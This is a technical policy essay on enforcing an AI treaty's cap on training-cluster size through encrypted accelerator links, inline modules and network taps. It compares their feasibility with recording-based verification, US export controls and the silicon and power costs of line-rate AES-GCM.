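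The best clue to whether Huawei's accelerators have link encryption is the security controller from the company's Zurich research center. Its designers meant it for accelerators without their own encryption and tested it with a Huawei accelerator. That suggests the chip they used lacked link encryption, although newer ones may have it.

The uncertainty matters most for Google's TPUs, because a module at the NIC would not encrypt traffic on the TPUs' own interconnect. On-die encryption could, but only if Google has built the circuits or would agree to add them. A treaty that relied only on NVIDIA's features would place weaker limits on the owners of these other chips.

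### Encryption that the operator can turn off

Confidential computing protects whoever is running a workload from everyone else, but a treaty has to restrict that same party. Under the "bare metal" option that NVIDIA introduced in October, for example, an AI developer rents whole servers, controls and verifies the software on them, and keeps the cloud company from seeing its model.

The most obvious problem is that confidential mode is optional. Under Oracle's instructions, the administrator turns it on for the GPU with a command-line tool. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* requires administrators to configure every GPU in a server that will use the mode. An owner who wants an unapproved cluster can leave the mode off and connect the chips as usual.

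Turning on confidential computing could help an owner cheat on a treaty. Inspectors might use a network tap, a device that copies traffic for later checking, to find out what a cluster is doing. If only the operator holds the keys, the tap records encrypted data, and the inspectors learn little more than its volume and timing. Wider use of confidential computing could therefore make a treaty harder to verify unless the treaty also governs the keys.

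To turn the feature into a limit on cluster size, NVIDIA would first have to make encryption mandatory. The chip would open its fast links only with encryption on, and no administrator's command could change that. The rule would also have to cover maintenance functions. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the GPU disables JTAG, a standard connection for debugging hardware, when it operates in confidential mode. A treaty version would have to keep JTAG disabled at all times.

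Someone other than the operator would also need to control the keys. Currently, software on the customer's CPU and firmware in the GPU agree on a session key through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties create a shared secret over a channel that others can read. Nobody outside has to approve the exchange, and nothing counts the chips involved. An adjustable cap also needs a way to check each chip's identity, which is more developed. NVIDIA builds a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture, and its online service can verify a signed report of the hardware and software before a customer trusts them with secrets. For a treaty, the firmware would also have to reject keys from any chip outside the approved group.

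Even that would not be enough if the CPU could pass the data on. The CPU holds the key to its traffic with the GPU and runs software the owner controls, so it could decrypt a block of gradients and forward it to any machine on the network. The chips would have to strictly limit the speed of this path, or the treaty would have to restrict the CPU's software as well. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding delay to PCIe connections as a further deterrent.

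Finally, the operator must not be able to replace the firmware that enforces these rules. NVIDIA's chips already have much of this protection. Secure Boot checks that NVIDIA has signed the firmware, and the hardware then prevents changes until the next reset. But NVIDIA can sign new firmware that removes the limit, perhaps under orders from its own government. A treaty could require signatures from several states in addition to NVIDIA's, and the chip would have to refuse older versions that lacked the rule.

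Secure Boot can also fail under physical attack. Petrie and Aarne describe a common method in which the attacker installs altered firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks the signature, so the check wrongly succeeds. Designers can make this harder by repeating important checks. Nertney and Mandakolathur list basic physical attacks, such as a device inserted on the PCIe connection, among the threats NVIDIA's system addresses, but they exclude sophisticated attacks, and a state trying to escape a treaty could use both kinds.

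### Supplying the keys from outside

In a hybrid design, the accelerator's circuits would encrypt and decrypt the data, while an external guarantee processor would decide which keys they receive. Petrie and Aarne's protocol already separates these jobs, so the main change would be to move the encryption circuits from the NIC to the accelerator die.

When a cluster of 1,024 accelerators started, each module would obtain the approved group's session keys, as in Petrie and Aarne's protocol, and pass them to its accelerator over a protected connection. A 256-bit AES key is 32 bytes long, so all 1,024 keys total about 33 kilobytes. The module would handle that much data when the cluster formed and whenever the keys changed, but it would never have to carry the training traffic.

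This makes the module far easier to build than one that encrypts NVLink. It could use slow, simple circuits that outsiders can inspect, and manufacturers could keep the same design when link speeds doubled. One type of module could serve NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs if both had suitable encryption circuits. The data would stay encrypted on every external wire, including links that a NIC-based module cannot reach.

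The drawback of building encryption into the accelerator is that inspectors would have to trust the accelerator itself to use the keys it received, to have no unencrypted mode, and to keep the keys secret. They could test some of this by giving a device on the link a copy of a session key and checking whether samples of traffic carried valid authentication tags. Leaks would be harder to detect, because a key is short enough that an accelerator with a hidden function could reveal it through slight variations in the timing of its packets. When an external module does the encryption, the accelerator never has the key and so cannot leak it.

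The module also needs a secure connection to the right accelerator. If the owner could disconnect the module and load other keys into the accelerator, the approved list would have no effect. To prevent this, the chip maker would have to write firmware that accepts keys only from the paired module. The hybrid therefore reduces the work of building a separate device but still requires the chip maker's cooperation.

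### Trusting the maker and replacing old chips

A rival state has good reason to distrust encryption inside a foreign accelerator. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University, lists proprietary components, undocumented functions and complicated interactions between CPU and GPU among the difficulties of studying NVIDIA's confidential computing. Petrie and Aarne cite a report that each NVIDIA GPU has 10 to 40 small processors besides its main computing circuits, and that one of them has full access to everything on the chip. An auditor would have to rule out hidden functions in any processor that could read the keys or switch off the encryption.

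Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the security functions in dedicated blocks on the die and publishing only those blocks' designs, which would let the maker protect most of its trade secrets. But inspectors would still need to confirm that every port on the chip connects through a published block, which would require seeing some of the surrounding design. They would have to repeat this work for each maker and each new generation of chip. China would have to accept the inspectors' assurance about NVIDIA's chips, and the United States would have to accept it about Huawei's.

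On-die encryption would also take years to reach most of the world's frontier computing power. Petrie and Aarne's estimates for redesigning the chips and displacing the old ones add up to 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. The design estimate, one to four years, is a rough guess because NVIDIA does not publish its design schedules. The displacement estimate, 2.7 to 3.9 years, is based on data on installed NVIDIA computing power from the research institute Epoch AI. If work began at the end of 2026, the change would be complete between about September 2030 and late 2034.

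NVIDIA's recent progress could shorten the wait. If the circuits on Rubin need only new firmware, most of the design time would be unnecessary, and the 2.7 to 3.9 years would start from Rubin's launch in 2026. Blackwell chips might also qualify, but Hopper chips without NVLink encryption would not, nor would any TPU or Huawei accelerator without suitable circuits.

The estimate has a further weakness when applied to a treaty. Old chips lose importance because companies install so many new ones, and Petrie and Aarne note that replacement would take longer if that growth slowed. A treaty that limited AI development might slow it, leaving the older, unrestricted chips with a larger share of the world's computing power for longer. A state that wanted to break the cap could build its cluster from those chips.

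## The case against controlling training through its links

Both a separate module and on-die encryption assume that the links between accelerators are a good place to limit training, and that the best way to use them is to lock out unapproved chips. Some critics argue, largely from the history of US export rules, that interconnect is a poor control point. Others agree that inspectors should watch the links but want them to record the traffic and check it later instead of locking out chips.

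### The 600 GB/s limit

In October 2022 the United States tried to use link speed to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to export a chip to China if it met two conditions. The first was that its connections to other chips, apart from memory, totaled at least 600 GB/s, counting both directions. The second was that its processing speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, was at least 4,800. A chip that performed 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second just met the second condition.

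The export controls covered only chips that met both the computing and interconnect thresholds, so a chip with slower links was exempt however fast it calculated. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, NVIDIA responded by modifying its A100 and H100 for the Chinese market and selling them as the A800, with 400 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth, and the H800, with 300 GB/s. Other published figures put the H800 at 400 GB/s, which is still well under the limit.

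A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it was dropping "interconnect bandwidth" as a test. It would now restrict any chip that exceeded either the old processing threshold or a new limit on performance density, which is processing speed relative to the chip's area. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) brought in the change on November 17, 2023, and the A800 and H800 came under control. (CSIS writes that the bureau also cut the processing threshold to 1,600, but the bureau's announcement says the old threshold stayed.)

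CSIS concludes that officials overemphasized interconnect speed and did not foresee how easily companies could get around the limit, either by understating a chip's link speed or by selling a chip whose speed the buyer could raise later. The text of the 2022 rule supports only the first concern. The rule relied on the speeds in makers' own manuals and brochures, which left room for understatement. But it also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher speed, so a later adjustment was not an obvious loophole. NVIDIA did not need either method, because it could sell chips with slower links.

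DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. V3 performed about as well as leading American models of the time, so the H800's slower links had not stopped a skilled developer from building a frontier model.

Proposals for stricter limits on links have critics too. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and gave networking restrictions built into the chip the lowest rating, meaning they have no clear path to implementation. One such proposal, which grew out of a Bureau of Industry and Security request for comment, would limit chips to less than 1 GB/s outside an authorized pod. Ansari objects that no such chips exist, that training methods that need little communication are improving quickly, and that nobody has worked out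 what bandwidth limit would stop frontier training while permitting legitimate scientific computing.

The rating is a judgment based on published literature, some of which lags behind the hardware. For example, Ansari writes that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet support work spread across several GPUs, although NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode already covered eight. Ansari is also more optimistic about limits on cluster size imposed from outside the chip, rating them "near-term", the second-highest rating. An inline module is outside the chip, but it probably belongs a step lower, with flexHEG, which Ansari rates as plausible but in need of research and a working prototype.

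### How a key differs from a speed limit

Supporters of encryption can reply that the 2022 rule limited the speed of each chip at the moment of sale but not how many chips a buyer could connect. A company with 10,000 A800s could wire all of them together. An encryption key, by contrast, limits which accelerators can join a group without limiting their speed. With a cap of 1,024, the accelerators in an approved group would use their links at full speed, and the company's other 8,976 could not read the group's traffic.

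The 2022 rule was also far too loose to affect the links that join servers into large clusters. An H100's NIC carries 100 GB/s counting both directions, a sixth of the limit. NVIDIA slowed down NVLink, which connects GPUs inside a server. DeepSeek's success is therefore good evidence that developers can cope with slower NVLink, but little evidence about a cluster whose servers cannot exchange readable data.

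Export rules also become harder to enforce once the goods have been delivered. One commenter on the 2022 rule warned the Bureau of Industry and Security that a Chinese computer installation could start below the threshold for a "supercomputer" and later grow past it with parts from other suppliers. The exporter would have no reliable way to find out. Under a system of expiring keys, the new accelerators would need authorization to join the cluster.

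This reply answers the complaint about link speed better than the wider complaint about thresholds. NVIDIA designed a product to fit just under a published number, and a cap on cluster size would be one too. An owner could build many clusters just under the cap and try to train one model across them over whatever links remained open. A treaty based on keys also requires much more of the parties than an export rule does, because it needs a trustworthy device on every accelerator, including those a suspicious rival already has. The bureau needed only paperwork and customs checks for its export rule.

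### Taps inside the cluster

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify a treaty, one of which uses network taps. Inspectors would first make sure that every accelerator's connections, or at least every server's, had a tamper-evident tap. The taps would save random samples of everything going in and out, including kernels, the small programs that accelerators run. Inspectors would rerun some of the kernels on separate computers that both sides had secured, to confirm that the accelerator's instructions did what its owner claimed. They would then compare the samples with the owner's declaration of what the cluster had done.

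Nobody yet knows how to compare a declared program with the observed traffic reliably. Baker and colleagues, who call the problem unsolved, suggest either predicting the traffic from the program or inferring the program from the traffic. A cap on cluster size would be easier to check than most rules, because inspectors would mainly need to know which accelerators had exchanged large amounts of data. They would still have to distinguish gradients from ordinary traffic, such as backups, and catch owners who passed gradients through an intermediate machine to hide their destination.

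The taps have to sample the data because there is so much of it. Baker and colleagues calculate that a tap on a fast link would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds. The NICs of 1,024 Rubin GPUs, sending at full speed, would produce about 205 terabytes per second, or nearly 18 million terabytes a day.

The best places for a tap are the links between accelerators and between an accelerator and its memory, but these are also the hardest to reach. They carry terabytes per second over proprietary connections, some of them sealed inside the chip package, and Baker and colleagues think that tapping them would require redesigning the hardware. NICs and switches carry around 100 GB/s, follow more open standards and are easier to replace, but a tap there misses whatever happens inside the server. Proposals for inline modules put them at the NIC for much the same reasons, and Baker and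 colleagues consider flexHEG closely related to their own taps. Both approaches might also need millions of devices, since NVIDIA alone was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024.

### Recording at the edge of the data center

Inspectors could avoid most of this traffic by recording only what crosses a boundary. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls such a boundary a digital perimeter, a system that stops data from entering or leaving an area unnoticed. The simplest version is an air gap, with no connection to the outside. In another, network hardware keeps a full copy of the traffic for the owner and sends the inspectors a stream of cryptographic commitments, which are short strings calculated from the data. A commitment does not reveal the data, but if the owner produces the data later, anyone can check that the two match.

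A third version encrypts all outgoing data instead of recording it. The hardware uses one key from the owner and another from the inspectors, so neither can read the data alone. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors could withhold their key until a newly trained model had passed its checks. The owner could run the training without interference but could not use the model elsewhere until then. The fourth version combines the commitments with this double encryption.

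Harack and colleagues considered it impractical to record every exchange between devices in a data center, because accelerators in a pod might exchange so much data. They propose recording at the edges of pods and of the data center instead. An owner who wanted to smuggle data out digitally would then have to defeat at least two devices.

They want detailed records because they assume that developers will be able to train large models across several data centers with little loss of efficiency. If that is right, capping the size of any one cluster matters much less, and inspectors need evidence of what each cluster computed. They chose this pessimistic assumption to test their proposals, so it is not evidence that such training already works well.

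Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give the most detailed design for a boundary device. It is a gateway on the links between a data center and the outside world, and it has two main stages:

- The sanitizing stage removes places where the owner could hide a message. It overwrites optional fields in each packet's header with random numbers, holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no information.
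- The hashing stage calculates a hash of the packets' contents and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. They can later pick any hash and require the owner to produce the data behind it, which a secure facility would check by repeating the computation.

Neither the owner nor the inspectors have to trust the other's processors. Passive optical splitters, which divert part of the light in a fiber, let each side watch what the other's equipment sends. The owner can confirm that the inspectors receive only correct hashes, and the inspectors can confirm that the owner has not altered them. The random numbers also come from both sides. Each device commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two by exclusive-or, so neither side can bias the result.

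Recording is affordable at this boundary because so little data crosses it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data center with 100,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, all answering customers' requests, would send out about 40 GB/s, less than the NIC of a single H100 can send. Storing a year of that output would take 1,260 petabytes of hard drives and cost about €22.5 million, which they put at under 1% of the data center's cost.

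The design still has gaps. AI systems do not always produce the same output when someone repeats a computation, so an owner could hide data in the differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data center with 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect software that gives exactly repeatable results to close most of this gap. The gateway does not limit what an owner hides in incoming data, and it depends on inspectors to rule out every other connection to the building. Nobody has built the gateway yet, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

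The main problem for a cap on cluster size is that the gateway does not record traffic inside the building. Gradients passing between two data centers would leave hashes that the owner would have to explain. But if the cap were 1,024 accelerators and the data center held 100,000, the owner could train on all of them without sending any gradients through the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues say inspectors would need taps on the internal network to catch hidden work directly, and they plan to describe these taps separately.

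### Recording compared with locking

An inline module has to process every bit. On a Rubin GPU's NICs, it would have to encrypt 1,600 Gb/s and decrypt the same amount, and training would slow down whenever it fell behind. A tap that works from an optical copy can discard most of the data. Suppose it saves one packet in a million, chosen at random, while an owner sends a terabyte of forbidden gradients in 4,096-byte packets. The tap would save about 244 of the roughly 244 million packets, and the chance that it would save none is e⁻²⁴⁴, or effectively zero. The difficulty is recognizing what the saved packets are.

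The gateway has to hash every packet, since any packet it skipped would be unaccounted for, and its sanitizing stage handles live traffic. In one of Cankaya and colleagues' examples, the gateway holds packets for 10 milliseconds. A chatbot's customers would not notice that delay, but it would be too long for accelerators that exchange data many times per training step, so engineers cannot simply move the same device inside the cluster.

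Accelerators in a training run regularly wait for one another's results, so one broken encryption module could stall the whole cluster, and a module with a hidden flaw could spoil the training. If a passive tap breaks, the training continues, but the record has a gap. That should make taps easier to accept for a state that fears sabotage.

Samples collected by taps may contain parts of the model and its training data, whereas the authority that approves keys learns only which accelerators are working together. Baker and colleagues would reduce this risk by keeping the taps off the internet and analyzing samples only on jointly guarded computers. Hashes can also leak information. Cankaya and colleagues point out that if each hash covered a single token (a word or piece of a word) in a standard wrapper, inspectors could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and look up which one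 produced each hash. They therefore recommend hashing longer stretches of output.

The most important difference is that a tap only reveals a violation, while a working gate prevents it. Taps may be enough against a state that wants to appear compliant. Large training runs take months, so an inspector who found forbidden traffic in the first week could raise the alarm long before the model was finished. Ansari argues that treaties should aim for this standard, as nuclear inspections do, rather than expect hardware that nobody can defeat. But if a state decides to break the treaty openly, it can unplug the taps and continue training at full speed, and the other parties get only a warning. A gate would keep the unapproved accelerators apart for as long as its protection held, which could give the other parties time to respond.

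That power also makes gates more dangerous to their owners. A wrong decision about keys could shut down a lawful data center, which is worse than the argument that follows a wrong reading from a tap. Baker and colleagues urge caution with any verification device that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action.

### Reading encrypted traffic later

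Encryption and taps can conflict, because a tap on an encrypted link records little beyond addresses and traffic volumes. Inspectors could use these to help estimate a cluster's size, but not to tell whether the data consisted of gradients. Baker and colleagues note that taps need either unencrypted traffic or a shared key. One option is to leave confidential computing off except during occasional tests, but owners who rely on it to protect their models would probably object.

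The better solution, which Cankaya and colleagues propose, is for the owner to store each session key with the records of that session. When an auditor later asks about a piece of recorded traffic, the owner gives the key to the secure verification facility, which decrypts the traffic and checks it. By then the key is no longer in use, so revealing it does not expose current work. Harack and colleagues similarly suggest a separate key for each workload, so that the owner never has to reveal the permanent keys built into its hardware.

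The owner must not be able to choose the keys freely, because it could hide a message in them. Cankaya and colleagues suggest generating keys jointly, like the gateway's random numbers. The owner must also be unable to substitute a different key at the audit. AES-GCM does not fully prevent this, since someone who knows two keys can construct a message that passes the authentication check under both. A simple remedy would be to give inspectors a hash of each session key when the session starts.

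An inline module could do much of this work. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, a guarantee processor already generates each session key, so the owner does not choose it. The processor could encrypt a copy of the key for the verification facility and send the inspectors a hash. Storing the keys would take almost no space compared with the traffic they decrypt. The same modules could then keep unapproved accelerators out while taps recorded the approved ones' traffic. However, the stored keys would become a target, because a spy who had copied the encrypted traffic could read all of it after stealing them. The facility would have to guard old keys for as long as the models and data they protected remained valuable.

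## What encryption at terabit speeds costs in silicon and power

For one Rubin GPU, an inline module has to encrypt 1.6 terabits per second (Tb/s) at the NICs, or 12 Tb/s on NVLink, and decrypt the same amount. The encryption circuits need little silicon or power at either speed. In a separate module, moving data on and off the chip takes most of the silicon and power.

### A first estimate for the H100

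Petrie and Aarne made an order-of-magnitude estimate by treating encryption as extra arithmetic for an H100. AES with a 256-bit key processes data in 14 rounds. They allow four operations per byte in each round, or roughly 50 in all, and assume that AES-GCM's authentication takes half as much work again, which brings the total to about 75. They multiply this by the speed of a connection and divide by 1.98 quadrillion, the number of operations on 8-bit integers (int8) that an H100 can perform each second. For NVLink:

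900 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.4%

The paper rounds the NVLink figure to 3%, and gives 11% for all traffic between the chip and its memory and 0.5% for PCIe. The printed PCIe formula mistakenly repeats the memory bandwidth of 3,000 GB/s, which would give 11% again. The H100's actual PCIe bandwidth, 128 GB/s, gives the stated 0.5%. Replacing the paper's rounded operation count with the exact 56 (fourteen rounds of four operations) raises the NVLink figure only to 3.8%.

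Int8 throughput is a poor guide to how much hardware encryption needs, however. An H100 reaches 1.98 quadrillion operations per second only in its tensor cores, which multiply and add grids of numbers. AES replaces bytes according to a fixed table and combines them by exclusive-or, and tensor cores can do neither. Encrypting in software on the GPU's general-purpose cores would take well over 3% of their time and leave the keys in software that the owner controls. A dedicated circuit would need far less than 3% of the chip.

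The proxy also changes with the number format. According to Tom's Hardware, Rubin can perform 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second in training. The same calculation puts the overhead of encrypting Rubin's NVLink at 0.6%, although Rubin has more than three times as much traffic to encrypt as the H100. Part of the drop from the H100's figure comes from counting operations on smaller numbers, which doesn't make AES any easier to compute. Petrie and Aarne's estimate is enough to show that the overhead is acceptable, but a better estimate has to start from real encryption circuits.

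### Counting the circuits

A pipelined AES circuit processes each block of data in many stages, but it can accept a new 128-bit block on every clock cycle. At 1 GHz, one pipeline therefore handles 128 Gb/s, or 16 GB/s. An H100's NVLink carries 450 GB/s in each direction, so it needs about 28 pipelines to encrypt and another 28 to decrypt. Rubin's NVLink, at 1,500 GB/s in each direction, needs about 94 of each, though it would have needed 113 at the speed NVIDIA first announced. Rubin's NICs need only 13 of each.

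Suppliers of ready-made circuit designs publish the sizes of these pipelines in gates, simple logic elements of about four transistors each. CAST's *AES-GCM Authenticated Encrypt/Decrypt Engine* comes in versions that process one or two blocks per cycle. Rambus' *AES-IP-61 / EIP-61 High speed low latency AES-GCM pipeline, 100Gbps* is an older and bulkier design with 28 parallel AES cores. *Tessera* (2026), a proposal for encrypting AI models on small devices, includes a projection for the AES part alone, without authentication.

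| Design | Manufacturing process | Speed | Gates | Gates per Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tessera*, AES only | 28 nm | 179 Gb/s | 100,000 | 560 |
| CAST, one block per cycle | 28 nm | 166 Gb/s | 330,414 | 1,990 |
| CAST, one block per cycle | 7 nm | 218 Gb/s | 257,711 | 1,180 |
| CAST, two blocks per cycle | 7 nm | 435 Gb/s | 496,217 | 1,140 |
| Rambus, 28 cores | Not given | 134 Gb/s | 890,000 | 6,640 |

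Encrypting Rubin's NVLink with CAST's largest 7-nanometer design would take 28 circuits in each direction, or about 28 million gates in total. A newer design, Rambus' *ICE-IP-63 High-Speed Inline Cipher Engine*, handles up to 2.4 Tb/s with 12 pipelines, so five in each direction would be enough. Its smallest version has 400,000 gates. If each of the 120 pipelines were that large, the total would be 48 million gates, or about 190 million transistors. Broadcom's Tomahawk 4, a 7-nanometer network switch chip, has over 31 billion transistors, according to TechPowerUp's *Broadcom Ships 25.6 Tbps Network Switch on 7 nm Chip*, so the encryption circuits would add well under 1% to a chip of that size.

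These counts are somewhat optimistic, because CAST's come from a design stage before wiring layout and because a module needs more than a cipher. Dhar and colleagues designed a 28-nanometer security controller that takes up 0.46 mm² and handles about 13 GB/s. Enough of these circuits for Rubin's NVLink would cover a little over 100 mm². CAST's circuits would cover about 19 mm² at the 0.4 square micrometers per gate that *Tessera* assumes for the same process. The logic that sorts packets and looks up keys may therefore need several times as much space as the encryption.

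The module must also store keys. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, each module in a cluster of 1,024 holds 1,023 incoming session keys. AES expands each 256-bit key into 15 round keys of 16 bytes, so the expanded keys take up about 246 kilobytes. If 100,000 accelerators all sent data to one another, each module would need 24 megabytes. That is a lot of on-chip memory, but few training runs need so many connections. The circuits must also switch keys whenever the next packet comes from a different sender, which Rambus's newer design can do on any clock cycle.

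The power draw is also modest. *Tessera* puts AES at about 0.5 picojoules per bit at 28 nanometers. One picojoule per bit at one terabit per second is one watt, and Rubin's NVLink carries 24 Tb/s counting both directions, so AES would draw 12 W. If authentication adds half as much again, as in Petrie and Aarne's count, the total is 18 W. *An IoT Endpoint System-on-Chip for Secure and Energy-Efficient Near-Sensor Analytics* (2016) cites a 65-nanometer AES circuit that achieved 620 Gb/s per watt, or 1.6 picojoules per bit. At that efficiency, AES would draw 39 W. Newer processes should use less energy per bit than either figure.

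### Why the ports cost more than the cipher

A separate encryption module needs two sets of fast ports, which use far more energy than AES does. To send data, a port has to turn the slow, parallel data inside the chip into a single fast stream and send it down a wire that distorts it. The port at the other end then has to correct the distortion.

*VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) breaks down the energy used by copper links that run at 200 Gb/s per lane. Combining the slow streams takes about 0.25 picojoules per bit, and packing two bits into each signal takes another 0.25. Correcting distortion takes about 0.5 if the data only has to reach the edge of the circuit board, but about 4 for a cable. The total for a cable, which can be only about a meter long, is about 5 picojoules per bit.

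In *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics*, Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues (2025) use the same figure to calculate that 14.4 Tb/s of scale-up bandwidth requires 72 W per GPU. They work for Lightmatter, which sells optical links as a replacement for copper, but their copper figure matches the other paper's. At Rubin's current 12 Tb/s, one set of ports would draw 60 W and a module with two sets 120 W.

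| Link, per accelerator | Speed in each direction | Encryption and decryption | Two added sets of ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 NIC | 0.4 Tb/s | 0.6 W | 4 W |
| H100 NVLink | 3.6 Tb/s | 5.4 W | 36 W |
| Rubin NICs | 1.6 Tb/s | 2.4 W | 16 W |
| Rubin NVLink | 12 Tb/s | 18 W | 120 W |

The table is based on assumptions of 0.75 picojoules per bit for encryption and 5 for the ports. A module beside the accelerator could use short-range ports on that side, at about 1 picojoule per bit, which would cut the power from 120 W to about 72 W. Optical connections would increase the power. Bernadskiy and colleagues give a figure of 21 picojoules per bit for a link with ordinary plug-in optical modules, so a separate box with optical fiber on both sides would draw about 67 W even at the speed of Rubin's NICs.

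For a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, modules on NVLink would draw about 10 kilowatts. That is about 8% of the 120-kilowatt power budget that Bernadskiy and colleagues give for a 72-GPU Blackwell rack, and would be a smaller share of a larger budget. They also cite NVIDIA's 2024 statement that plug-in optics for the rack's NVLink connections would have needed 20 kilowatts. Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% ordinarily, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% with high-level political support. Power is only part of the cost, but modules on NVLink would probably need strong political support.

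Each module would also need a large chip. A module for one Rubin GPU handles the GPU's traffic twice, so at the 3.6 TB/s NVIDIA first announced, it would need 7.2 TB/s of port capacity. That matches one NVLink switch chip, since NVIDIA describes switch trays that each hold four chips and carry 28.8 TB/s. The rack has nine trays, with 36 switch chips, and would need 72 modules. Adding them would triple the number of chips of this class in the rack.

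A module could be simpler than a switch, because it sends everything from one side to the other without choosing among dozens of destinations. But it could not be much smaller. Bernadskiy and colleagues explain that conventional port circuits have to fit along a chip's edge, so a chip with this much bandwidth needs a long edge even if it contains little logic.

A module that replaces the NIC adds no ports, so it needs only a few extra watts, for encryption. NVLink encryption makes economic sense mainly on the accelerator die, or in the hybrid design where an outside processor supplies only the keys.

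### Encryption at these speeds is already on sale

Many NICs already encrypt at line rate. Broadcom (2025) announced Thor Ultra, an 800 Gb/s NIC for AI clusters that encrypts and decrypts at line rate with PSP, a per-packet encryption protocol. ServeTheHome's *Broadcom Thor Ultra Ethernet NIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the 5-nanometer chip has 2.4 billion transistors and draws at most 40 to 42 W. By CAST's figures, four encryption circuits would cover both directions with about 8 million transistors, a third of one percent of the chip's total. They would draw about 1.2 W.

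NVIDIA's ConnectX-8, another 800 Gb/s NIC, also has line-rate encryption, according to slides from Hot Chips (2025), a conference for chip designers. NVIDIA's datasheet for its successor, ConnectX-9, lists AES-GCM circuits for 128-bit and 256-bit keys. Two 800 Gb/s NICs match the 1.6 Tb/s that one Rubin GPU has on the scale-out network, so ordinary commercial NICs provide the encryption throughput a treaty would need at that network's edge.

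Broadcom's Jericho4 switch chip shows that encryption hardware can also be built to run at NVLink's speeds. Mouser's *Broadcom BCM99450 Jericho4 Ethernet Switch Routers* lists a capacity of 51.2 Tb/s, with line-rate encryption on all ports, and All About Circuits reports that turning encryption on does not reduce throughput. From the published details, The Next Platform's *Broadcom Stretches Switching Across Datacenters With Jericho 4* infers that one version has 128 lanes of 200 Gb/s for Ethernet and another 128 for connections to other switch chips. An inline module would have a similar layout, and 25.6 Tb/s on each side would be enough for the NVLink traffic of two Rubin GPUs. However, Jericho4 is built for Ethernet and could not simply plug into NVLink, and it is a large chip with deep packet buffers that a module would not need.

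Circuit designs for encrypting links inside the server are also for sale. Secure-IC's *AES-GCM Ultra-Low Latency* handles 64 GB/s on PCIe, the one-way bandwidth of an H100's PCIe connection. For UALink, the open standard for scale-up links, Secure-IC's *UALinkSec ENGINE* reaches 800 Gb/s with 256-bit keys. Matching the bandwidth of Rubin's NVLink would take 15 of these engines in each direction.

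Synopsys, which licenses chip designs, sells a competing UALink design. In *Securing UALink*, Neustadter and van der Leest (2026) write that UALink's developers first left security to other layers of the system and later added a dedicated security framework. They describe encryption as mandatory and authentication as optional, but a treaty would have to require both.

*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes ITX, a set of security extensions built into the GC200, an AI accelerator from the British company Graphcore. Four AES-GCM circuits, two for each direction, encrypt the chip's PCIe traffic at line rate. Each handles 16 GB/s, equal to one 16-byte AES block per cycle at 1 GHz. All of ITX takes up less than 1% of the 7-nanometer chip. Confidential training of the largest model the team tried took 3% longer than ordinary training.

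ITX is good evidence that encryption fits on an accelerator, but its figure of "less than 1%" of the chip can't simply be scaled up to faster links. Rubin's NVLink carries about 47 times as much traffic as the four circuits do, and multiplying 1% by 47 gives an upper limit of nearly half the chip. That limit is far too high, because the 1% is itself only a ceiling and includes other security features. CAST's gate counts are a better guide. ITX also leaves the links between Graphcore chips unencrypted. Those links matter most for a cap on cluster size, and Vaswani and colleagues say a later chip could encrypt them.

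None of this hardware would enforce a treaty as it stands. Rambus's newer design, for example, takes its keys from the host CPU and lets the surrounding system choose whether to encrypt each packet or pass it through unchanged. Both features would have to change. This requires only small changes to the circuit, but a commercial encrypting NIC is not enough without them.

### Running out of nonces

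At these speeds, a module can use up its nonces surprisingly fast, because AES-GCM needs a new one for every packet. Suppose a module on an H100's NVLink sends 256-byte packets at the full 450 GB/s:

450 × 10⁹ / 256 ≈ 1.76 billion packets per second

A 32-bit counter has about 4.3 billion (2³²) possible values. The module would use them all in 2.4 seconds, and a module on a Rubin GPU's NVLink would take about 0.7 seconds.

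Picking nonces at random instead would not help for long. AES-GCM normally uses 96-bit nonces, so the chance that at least two of n random nonces match is roughly n²/2⁹⁷. That chance is about one in nine billion after 2³² packets, but around 14% after a day at the H100's rate, which is about 150 trillion packets. The US standard for AES-GCM therefore allows no more than 2³² messages under one key when nonces are random, which brings the limit back to 2.4 seconds.

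Replacing the session keys that often would be impractical in Petrie and Aarne's protocol. At a millisecond per operation, a cluster of 1,024 accelerators needs about two seconds to exchange new keys. An H100's module would therefore spend most of its time exchanging keys, and a Rubin module could not finish one exchange before the next was due.

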